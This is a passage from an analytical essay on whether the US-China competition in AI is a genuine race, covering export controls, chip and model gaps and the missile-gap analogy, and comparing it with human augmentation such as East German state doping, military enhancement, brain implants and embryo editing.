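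President Trump has made the same case. Rendall and colleagues record that in September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration compared the competition to the space race and made global dominance its aim. Hegseth has clearly put speed before safety, saying that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

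Administration officials disagree on what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026). David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic aim to a race to secure oil, and a military aim to a race to build nuclear weapons. Pursuing the economic aim means trying to spread the technology, which a country preparing for war would want to keep from others.

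Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI could do much of this work instead. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Anthropic also fears that a government with the best model could put a new military or hacking ability into use within weeks. It proposes restricting China's access to chips. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stops Chinese companies from smuggling American chips, renting them abroad and copying American models through distillation. Otherwise, Anthropic expects the two countries to be almost level.

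The worry about repression is harder to dismiss than talk of permanent dominance, because it does not depend on the race having a finish line. But the surveillance in Xinjiang did not require the world's best models, and an American lead of 12 to 24 months would only delay the Chinese police in gaining any particular ability. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

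Anthropic thinks a long lead would also be good for safety, because companies that are nearly level will feel pressure to release AI models without proper tests. This is consistent with most of the race models described earlier, but a lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed using some of the American lead over China to slow AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate democracies militarily.

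### The case against a race

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that no country can win at AI the way the United States won the race to the Moon. Ideas about AI spread so quickly that a leader often helps its rivals by moving ahead. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI was secretive about how it built o1, but the model's release showed competitors that letting a model reason for longer was worth the effort. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

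The economic advantage may not last either. Customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, and a model, unlike a social network, does not become much more useful to them as more people use it. Arbel and Tokson think a military lead would also be temporary unless the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. If American officials have that in mind, they should say so, because the public may not understand "winning" to mean a war of domination.

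Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. These technologies depend on factories, huge investment and practical manufacturing knowledge, which are harder to copy than an idea. But Anthropic's argument is largely about those same chips and the machines that make them. Both sides agree that knowledge about AI leaks, and disagree about how far it can take a country that lacks the chips.

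An intelligence explosion would be a more important exception. In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson doubted that it would produce a lasting lead, since returns on research usually diminish and AI developers would still run short of chips and electricity. In September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Faster progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable, but the lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its pursuers. Estimates of the gap between the two countries showed little sign of that by July.

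Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questions what it means to lead in AI. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country with a better model would also still need minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. This is a fair objection to Amodei's military argument, which requires a particular advantage that the other side cannot counter, not just a higher-ranked model.

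Other critics worry that talk of a race could cause one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could encourage corner-cutting and make it harder for countries to cooperate, even if nobody was racing. In later work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

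There is a little direct evidence of the effect they describe. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and a better test is whether China has changed its aims in response to American talk of a race, which has been common since 2017.

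### What China says it wants

China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, partly to help the economy cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a tool for many industries rather than a machine that matches people at everything.

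The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but Chinese developers have had much less money for it than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, argues that AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. China's investment in robots could therefore be partly an investment in AGI, though a large manufacturing country has many other uses for robots.

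The Transformer article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently confirm his view. There is also evidence against his view. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) reports that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping told China's senior leaders to "face up to the gap" in AI and to seize the initiative. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, took this as a sign that China is mobilising to overtake the United States. The instruction shows ambition, but Xi was referring to shortages of basic theory and core technologies, and a government that wanted only to stop depending on American suppliers could have said the same.

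Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, but a state crash programme for AGI would probably need to concentrate a great deal of computing power. Transformer found no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to do this. Rendall and colleagues also do not see the level of secrecy and technology control that surrounded the nuclear arms race. On this evidence, China wants to be a leading AI power but has not staked its future on reaching AGI first. That could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that the United States was about to reach AGI.

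China is competing hard in other ways. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already widely used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are cheap and adaptable, and no American alternative matches their combination of price and performance. The committee believes China is deliberately using state policy and capital to make other countries dependent on its models. The low prices could also just be how companies with weaker models attract customers. Either way, the two countries are competing for users, which doesn't require either to believe in AGI.

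### How far behind is China?

Most 2026 estimates put the best American models months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic's paper in May put the lead at several months or more, and the July estimate was about four months. In November the House Homeland Security Committee said Chinese models performed near the frontier. On December 1, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development and that the American lead was "nowhere near that long". These estimates are uncertain, partly because companies in both countries keep some of their best models private.

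The gap in chips is far larger. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith cited an estimate that American chip production that year would equal about 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. The estimate for Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, was between 62,000 and 160,000, so American output would be between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. Anthropic expected Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia alone in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027.

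These figures exaggerate the difference in what developers can use, because they cover only one year's new chips and leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad. The American lead in total data centre capacity is less than two to one, but that total includes ordinary computing, and older chips use more electricity for the same work. China's real disadvantage in computing power for AI probably lies between the two comparisons.

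China's strength is electricity. The country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, according to Chhabra. Its grid keeps at least 80% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15% more. If power becomes scarcer than chips, the American advantage could shrink.

It is hard to explain why Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones when the gap in chips is so large. Clever engineering may make up for much of the missing computing power, in which case chip controls will achieve less than Anthropic hopes. Anthropic attributes the small gap in models to distillation and to American chips that Chinese companies were not supposed to have. If that is right, the gap in models should widen once the United States closes those routes, and if it stayed the same, that would be good evidence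 against Anthropic's view.

### How export controls work

An export control requires a company to get a licence from its government before selling certain goods to certain foreign buyers. American rules cover the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, so that China cannot easily make the chips itself. The rules also apply to many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories use American technology.

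The first Trump administration encouraged the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which no other company makes. In October 2022 the Biden administration added much broader restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI through the chips it runs on. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, China struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers. It is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them busy.

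The controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them, which leaves a large gap. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a foreign data centre whose chips it could not legally import. Alibaba and ByteDance now train their main models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Smuggling is another problem. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

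Supporters of the controls quote Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money (Hashim, 2025, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*). Chinese officials and state media tend to call the controls futile, which Hashim describes in *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* as posturing before trade talks. The executives are more credible, because they know what their engineers lack and gain little prestige from admitting it. But they also want to buy more chips, and they can use a shortage to excuse a weaker model.

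Opponents of the controls believe they help China in the long run. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. But China already had a reason, since it launched its major chip programmes years before the 2022 controls. The controls probably gave Huawei more customers, because Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia need another supplier.

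American policy has shifted between these views. In December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to resist sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. The administration later allowed H200 shipments to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing, since a government that feared losing a race to AGI would be unlikely to supply its rival. However, the USCC's website lists an appearance a year later, on December 3, 2026, in which two of the commission's members described a bipartisan push for tighter controls.

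Because the same chips train both medical and military models, Chinese leaders can reasonably see the controls as an attempt to hold back their whole economy, even if American officials care only about weapons and repression. This is a security dilemma of the kind Jervis described. American promises of good intentions do not resolve it, because China would still lack the chips if those intentions changed.

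### How companies and governments push each other on

American companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website. The following year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used the same argument.

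Companies also cite China when they want government help. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from building data centres faster to relaxing copyright rules on training data. Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks the idea of an arms race helps American AI companies win support from their own government and perhaps from others.

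These interests make the companies' statements weak evidence that China is a dangerous competitor, though the claim could still be true. In the dispute over chips, for example, Nvidia and Anthropic both appeal to the national interest and recommend the policy that suits their business. Nvidia, which would earn money from sales to China, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, says that America wins by withholding chips.

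People also move between government and AI companies. Chhabra helped create the 2022 chip controls, according to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, and later asked Congress on Anthropic's behalf to tighten them. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main appointees on AI, had been a managing director at Scale AI. When Trump was inaugurated, Alexandr Wang, the head of that company, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI war". Such people may believe what they say, but they also make officials and companies more likely to share the same assumptions about China.

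Governments treat companies as national assets. The Trump administration promotes exports of American AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Officials have also used their powers against American companies. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration put export controls on two of the company's models. Anthropic says the Chinese army uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. Each government can cite the other's partnerships with companies as a reason for its own.

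Commercial competition can therefore look like competition between states, and then strengthen it. OpenAI released o1 to get ahead of other companies. DeepSeek answered with R1 in January 2025, on the same day that Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. R1 cannot have caused that decision, but Sacks soon cited it as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Having fewer safety rules can in turn let companies release their next products sooner.

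### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 the United States raced to overcome a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Sputnik's launch showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach America, but not how many missiles it had built. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and often assumed they would produce that many. The US Air Force, which wanted a larger missile force of its own, made higher estimates than the army and navy.

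John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the charge that the Eisenhower administration had allowed a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not fully make his case without revealing secret photographs. Satellites began supplying better pictures in August 1960. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high.

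The United States kept building missiles after it discovered its mistake, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the real American lead. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. The American error gave Soviet leaders a larger force to match, though they might have built as many missiles anyway.

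The comparison with AI is closest where people infer China's intentions from its abilities. China has the engineers and electricity for a large AGI programme, as the Soviet Union had the factories for hundreds of missiles, but that does not mean China has decided to start such a programme. The people who warn of a Chinese AGI programme also often know more about AI than the officials they advise and stand to gain from a larger American effort, as the Air Force did.

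The comparison is weaker for the models themselves. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, whereas nobody outside the Soviet government could count its missiles in 1957. Most of those who call for a race in 2026 also say that the United States is ahead, but they may be overestimating how hard China is trying to take the lead in AGI. Satellites can photograph a large new data centre, but not what its chips are training. The opposite error is also possible, because a government that relied only on China's published plans would be slow to notice if China began a secret programme to take the lead.

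## Does human augmentation follow the same pattern?

Human augmentation follows the same pattern only partly. In sport, rivalry between states led the East German government to secretly drug thousands of athletes and hide their injuries. The evidence of a race in military enhancement, brain implants and embryo editing is much weaker, and armies and companies publicise much of the work on exoskeletons and implants.

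### East Germany's State Plan 14.25

After East Germany collapsed in 1990, the molecular biologist Werner Franke and Brigitte Berendonk, a former Olympic discus thrower, recovered secret reports, doctoral theses and police files on the country's doping programme. Their paper, *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (1997), describes how East German doctors began giving male athletes Oral-Turinabol, an anabolic steroid, in 1966. Anabolic steroids act like the male sex hormone testosterone and help build muscle. Athletes in other countries, notably the United States, were already using them.

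East Germany had followed its rivals in giving steroids to men. Before the 1968 Olympics, its officials also began giving them to women, on whom the drugs had a far greater effect. One shot-putter improved by about two metres after taking two tablets a day for eleven weeks. Few women then had a chance of winning strength events without steroids. The practice spread to other communist countries and, from the mid-1970s, to West Germany and the United States.

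In 1974 sports officials announced steroid tests for the European athletics championships. According to Franke and Berendonk, athletes had to take steroids to be competitive as long as even a few rivals did, but a positive test would embarrass a government that had repeatedly pledged to fight doping. On October 23 a commission of the ruling party approved a nine-page plan that made drugs part of athletes' training, ordered research into avoiding detection and declared the programme a state secret. The research became known as State Plan 14.25. Officials seem to have destroyed every copy of the decision except one, which survived in the files of the Stasi, the secret police.

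Each year, doctors treated more than 2,000 athletes preparing for international competitions. *State-sponsored doping in GDR elite sport* cites estimates of up to 15,000 in total, most of them minors. Swimmers usually started at 14. Coaches told children the tablets were vitamins, watched them swallow them and forbade them to tell their parents. Doctors also gave female gymnasts a steroid called mestanolone, which had not been through even the first stage of human trials. Manfred Höppner, the deputy head of the sports medical service, told the Stasi that he would not take responsibility for this.

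The programme relied on a laboratory in Kreischa that the International Olympic Committee had accredited to detect doping. The laboratory tested East German athletes shortly before they travelled, so that officials could keep anyone likely to fail at home. In the early 1980s international testers began to measure the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, an inactive hormone, in urine, and treated a ratio above 6 as a sign of doping. The state-owned drug company Jenapharm then produced epitestosterone, which had no commercial use, so that doctors could inject it to lower the ratio. Höppner, who served on international doping committees, told the Stasi in 1984 that he would break the seals on some weightlifters' samples and swap the urine. After a shot-putter tested positive in 1977, no athlete in the programme failed an international test.

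The doctors also kept careful records of the injuries, which included liver damage, ovarian cysts and permanently deepened voices. Surgeons removed breast tissue from at least 12 men. Höppner reported that athletes who became pregnant while taking steroids had to have abortions, because the drugs could harm the fetus. In April 1977 a shot-putter fell into a coma from liver failure. His wife, a pharmacist, told a district official, who called the use of the drugs a crime. The authorities then confiscated the medical records and kept the man in a closed hospital for almost a year. He did not speak publicly about it until 1994, so other athletes on the same drug could not learn from his case.

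This is much stronger evidence than any we have about AI companies, because the government's own files record both the pressure from rivals and the decision to hide the harm. But rivalry is only part of the explanation. Athletes in many countries doped, and *Sex differences in elite track and field performances* traces state doping in several of them, including the Soviet Union, to Cold War competition for prestige. East Germany also had a secret police force with more than 1,000 informers in sport, and it could threaten to expel a girl from school if she wanted to stop. A government without those powers would have found such a large programme much harder to conceal.

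### A game in which every athlete dopes

Suppose two equally good athletes, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Doping damages an athlete's health, which lowers their result by 3. An athlete who dopes always beats one who does not. If both dope or both stay clean, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5. The table gives A's result first.

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
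| **A dopes** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stays clean, A gets 7 by doping and 5 by staying clean. If B dopes, A gets 2 by doping and nothing by staying clean. A therefore does better by doping in either case, and so does B. Both dope and get 2, although each would get 5 if both stayed clean. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it persists as long as the harm to health is less than half the value of the prize.

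Drug tests can change the result even if they miss most dopers. Suppose a test catches one doper in five, and a doper who fails it forfeits the prize to a rival who passes. An athlete who dopes against a clean rival wins four times in five and gets 8 − 3 = 5, the same as by staying clean. Against a rival who dopes, doping brings 1.8 and staying clean brings 2. Once the tests catch more than one doper in five, each athlete does better by staying clean, whatever the rival does. East Germany's work on evasion kept the chance of being caught far below one in five.

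Sports authorities introduced some random drug tests outside competitions in 1989, and the world's best results in women's throwing events then fell. The longest women's javelin throw of 1996 was more than 10 metres short of the 1988 world record. Franke and Berendonk attribute the decline to the tests. But the East German doping programme ended at almost the same time, so the tests may explain only part of it.

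The table assumes that athletes decide whether to dope. In East Germany the government decided for them, including for a 14-year-old who thought she was taking vitamins, and the government did not suffer the damage to health. Without the 3 that the table subtracts for that damage, tests have to catch half of all dopers before staying clean is the better choice whatever the rival does. The government may not even have preferred a contest without doping. From 1972 East Germany, with 17 million people, was near the top of the Olympic medal tables with the United States and the Soviet Union, and it would probably have ranked lower if nobody had doped.

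### What armies use now

Drugs are the oldest form of military enhancement. Soldiers have long taken opioids and amphetamines, as the Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes. The US Army and Air Force have both studied modafinil. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) described this research as generally small. It also thought commanders had encouraged a lot of unregulated enhancement by making caffeine and dietary supplements easy to get.

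Exoskeletons are spreading in the Chinese army. Defense One's *Iron Man in the Himalayas?* (2025) reports that the state-owned arms maker Norinco supplied unpowered frames to troops on the Tibetan border in 2020. A later powered suit lets one soldier carry a 110-pound box of ammunition. Units in at least three regional commands have trained with exoskeletons. Much of this comes from Chinese military media and the manufacturers, so the army is not hiding the technology and may be exaggerating how well it works. The suits are also useful at 4,500 to 5,500 metres, where thin air exhausts soldiers, whether or not Indian troops across the border have them.

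Genetic changes and brain implants for healthy soldiers are still only plans or speculation, as far as public evidence shows. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written with a German military planning office, rated genetics and brain interfaces as potentially the most transformative methods but technically immature. It predicted that helping soldiers sleep and eat better would bring large gains at low cost. Those improvements are unlikely to cause an arms race, because an army benefits from well-rested soldiers whatever its rivals do.

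The same report nevertheless warns of a new arms race and says that national interest may ultimately dictate whether countries use the technology. In the foreword, a German and a British general warn that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and will not be bound by the same ethical and legal considerations. The report does not represent official policy, but the British armed forces' Strategic Command (2021) said in a blog post that being left behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than in cyber warfare.

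France reached a similar conclusion with more explicit limits. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) covers only methods that cross the body's barrier, such as drugs and implants, which excludes most exoskeletons. The committee held that France must not inhibit research, because its forces could fall behind in capability or lose status compared with its allies. Competition for status among allies can evidently drive military augmentation too. But the committee would prohibit genetic enhancement and anything that affects a soldier's free will in deciding to fire. It wants augmentations to be reversible where possible, and soldiers to consent in principle, with exceptions.

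The Defence Ethics Committee also described how a race could start inside a single unit. Augmented soldiers might come to see unaugmented ones as a burden or a danger, and the unaugmented soldiers might then feel obliged to accept the same treatment. The committee called this "implicit coercion". Athletes whose rivals dope face similar pressure, but for soldiers it comes from their comrades and superiors.

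According to IFLScience, Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, said that France was not developing invasive augmentations at the time but did not rule them out. Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021), in *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, objected that changing a fighter's human characteristics was unjustifiable. They could do so because France had published its reasoning, whereas East German doctors and athletes had no such account from their government.

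### The claim about Chinese soldiers

On December 3, 2020, John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had tested methods of biological enhancement on members of its army. He cited American intelligence but, as Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering 'Super Soldiers'?* points out, offered no evidence that China was trying to alter its soldiers genetically.

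Chinese officers have written about augmenting soldiers. *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (Kania and VornDick, 2019) found that Chinese military scientists and strategists consistently emphasised biology. *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare* (Wortzel, 2022) describes a book in which Zhang Shibo, a former president of China's National Defense University, suggests that genetic engineering or links between people and machines could improve soldiers' performance. But an officer's book about future war is weak evidence that an experiment has taken place, and British and German planners have published similar ideas.

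Ratcliffe's wording was also broad enough to cover very different activities. A trial of a drug for altitude sickness or an American study of modafinil could count as an attempt at biological enhancement. If he meant research like this, his claim is quite likely true but not very alarming. If he meant gene editing, nobody has published evidence for it. Secret tests remain possible, as the East German files show, but that possibility is not evidence for his claim.

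Each side can cite the other's research as a reason for its own. Wortzel reports that Chinese articles on biomedical threats generally treat the United States as the leader in research on the brain and thinking. In his experience, Chinese officers who praise a foreign army's achievements are implicitly asking for the same capability. The U.S. National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, raised the possibility of genetically enhanced soldiers and argued that countries that win the innovation race tend to win wars. Breaking Defense (2025) judged the commission's "super soldiers" barely plausible.

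Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025), in *Augmentation Nation*, cite scholars' warnings that the competition could become a security dilemma in which each side feels compelled to outdo the other's enhancements. They argue that formal arms control would be difficult, partly because it is hard to monitor what a state does to its soldiers in a laboratory. They want the United States to invest more, partly because they think China might lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030. But they also report that biotechnology received less than 4% of the 2024 budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and that the Pentagon has no unified strategy for augmentation. A government that believed it was in an urgent race would probably spend more and have a plan. Fear of falling behind is well documented on both sides, but so far it has led mostly to reports rather than enhanced soldiers.

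### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface turns electrical signals from the brain into commands for a computer or another device. In 2025, seven Chinese government bodies published a joint plan for the industry that called for major technical breakthroughs by 2027. China wants globally competitive companies in the field by 2030, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Conducts World's First Commercial Brain Chip Surgery* (2026).

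In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved an implant called NEO for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries. Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026) describes it as the first invasive brain-computer interface approved anywhere for use outside clinical trials. A patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant that summer, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). In July Neuralink had more than 20 patients in its trials but still lacked full approval in the United States.

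NEO and Neuralink's implant are rather different devices, though headlines such as Business Today's *China beats Elon Musk's Neuralink to market* (2026) present them as competitors in a race. NEO's sensors rest on the membrane around the brain, while Neuralink's threads go into the brain tissue. A less invasive device may simply be easier to approve. The patient numbers are also hard to compare. In December 2026 Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* reported that about 120 people in China had lived with implants for more than a month. That figure covers a whole country's industry, while Neuralink's leaves out American competitors such as Synchron and Paradromics.

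Rivalry probably affects how much money governments and investors provide, but it is less clear that it makes anyone careless. In December 2022 Reuters reported complaints from current and former Neuralink employees that pressure from Elon Musk to work faster had led to botched experiments and needless animal deaths. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture later found no violations of animal research rules apart from a 2019 incident that the company had reported itself. The employees' complaints resemble those of OpenAI's testers, and in both cases it is unclear whether a demanding boss would have hurried them even without competitors.

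Companies publicise their successes because they need patients and investors. *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) relays claims by the Chinese company StairMed that several severely paralysed trial patients have gone back to work. Companies have less reason to announce problems promptly. Some threads in Neuralink's first patient came loose within weeks of surgery in January 2024, but the company did not disclose this until May. Even so, regulators oversee these trials and patients can talk to reporters, which makes lasting concealment much harder than it was in East Germany.

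All of these patients had lost abilities that the implants are meant to restore, so they have much more to gain than a healthy person would. A risk worth taking for someone who cannot move may not be worth taking for a student or a pilot. A race to enhance healthy people would require implants that outperform typing by enough to justify brain surgery.

### Edited babies

He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, concealed his experiment from the public until November 2018, when MIT Technology Review found documents about it. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison after finding that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and arranged for other people to take the men's blood tests. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people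 from HIV. Doctors could already safely prevent an infected father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm.

He's team did have competitors in mind. It described an increasingly competitive worldwide effort to apply gene editing, in which it hoped to stand out, in an ethics statement quoted by MIT Technology Review. The court found that the three men had been seeking fame and profit. Their competition was closer to the biologists' race to publish than to an arms race between states. Fear of being stopped explains the secrecy better than fear of being copied, since Chinese rules already prohibited what He was doing.

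The case revealed weak oversight, as Davis and colleagues argue. They also treat it as a sign of China's readiness to push the boundaries of biological experiments, but a state that wanted such experiments for military advantage would have had little reason to imprison the man with the most experience of them. In 2021 China also made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

Commercial interest has since grown in the United States. Press reports in 2025 named at least three startups with plans to edit embryos: Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive said it had raised $30 million and would study whether the technique could be safe before trying to produce a child. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked at countries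 with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. The US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Manhattan Genomics was first called the Manhattan Project, but that name is poor evidence of a race. The three companies talk mostly about preventing inherited diseases, which parents would want regardless of what other parents did. There is still a real danger that the companies will cut corners, because the first to produce a healthy child would get far more attention than the second. Companies that move abroad to avoid a ban could also put their work out of sight of the regulators best able to check it. There is no public evidence yet that any of the three has started a pregnancy, so it is too early to know whether competition will make them hurry.

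### Does it help if everyone is enhanced?

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for something whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. An athlete's steroids are an almost pure example, because if every shot-putter takes them and throws two metres further, the same people win and everyone's health is damaged. A race for such a good wastes whatever people put into it.

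Nick Bostrom replied in *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003) that many enhancements are different. He accepted that height is largely positional, since tall men may have an advantage over shorter ones but nobody would gain if all men grew taller. But good health is valuable even if everyone else is healthy too, and a person who resists infection is less likely to pass it on. A more intelligent person might discover a treatment that helps people without the enhancement. The philosopher Allen Buchanan makes a similar case in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), comparing enhancement with literacy, which is more useful to each person when others can read.

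We can test this reply with the doping table. Suppose an enhancement still lowers its user's payoff by 3 and still wins the prize, but also gives the user a benefit worth 4 outside the contest, such as better health. If both people use it, they are still competing, but each gets 5 − 3 + 4 = 6, which is more than the 5 they would get without it.

If only the rival is enhanced, the unenhanced person gets nothing from the contest. Wider benefits worth 2, such as discoveries or lower infection rates, would raise that person's result to 2, still less than the 5 expected when nobody was enhanced. Such benefits would have to be worth more than 5 to make up for the lost chance of winning. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest where people are not competing for a fixed prize, as with resistance to disease and scientific research, and weaker for places at a selective university.

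Intelligence has both kinds of value, so it is hard to predict whether people would race for it. A drug that helped medical students concentrate could raise their grades at the expense of their classmates and also make them better doctors. Military enhancements are more positional, because an army's strength matters mainly in comparison with its enemy's. But an exoskeleton that prevents back injuries helps the soldier who wears it even if the other army has them too.

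### Why the AI race is faster and the harm spreads further

Most forms of augmentation develop slowly. A steroid can improve performance in weeks, but a brain implant needs years of trials, and a child edited as an embryo would take about two decades to grow up. A few months' lead would bring very little military or economic advantage, so there is less reason to hurry than in AI, where one generation of models can help build the next. In the race models' terms, augmentation is much less decisive. Prizes for being first, such as a medal or scientific fame, can still make individuals reckless, as they did He Jiankui.

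But far more people could take part in human augmentation than in frontier AI. Building a frontier AI model costs billions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford, while He Jiankui needed only a small team and access to a fertility clinic. In 2019, a Chinese army contest drew more than 50 exoskeleton prototypes from 25 developers, according to Defense One. Governments would find it harder to monitor every clinic than every large data centre, but they also have less need to, because one reckless clinic would harm few patients and would not give its country a lasting lead.

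People can easily reverse some augmentations, by taking off an exoskeleton or stopping modafinil, but removing an implant requires another operation. Some of the East German women's voices never recovered, and the women kept some of their added strength after they stopped taking steroids, so a ban could not immediately restore fair competition. An embryo edit cannot be undone, and the person may pass it on to their children. The most permanent augmentations therefore pose a similar problem to open-weight AI models, which developers cannot recall, although edits spread much more slowly because they pass only from parent to child, whereas anyone can copy a model in hours.

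Augmentation mostly harms the person who receives it, who may have had little say. The officials behind State Plan 14.25 risked embarrassment if an athlete failed a drug test, but their own health was not at risk, and they worked much harder to avoid positive tests than to prevent injuries. AI developers have somewhat more reason to be careful about the worst disasters, since they and their families could be among the victims. But an AI disaster could harm millions of people who never used the system, whereas even the largest known doping programme injured only the athletes who took the drugs and, in some cases, their unborn children.

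## How could the race lead to unrest at home?

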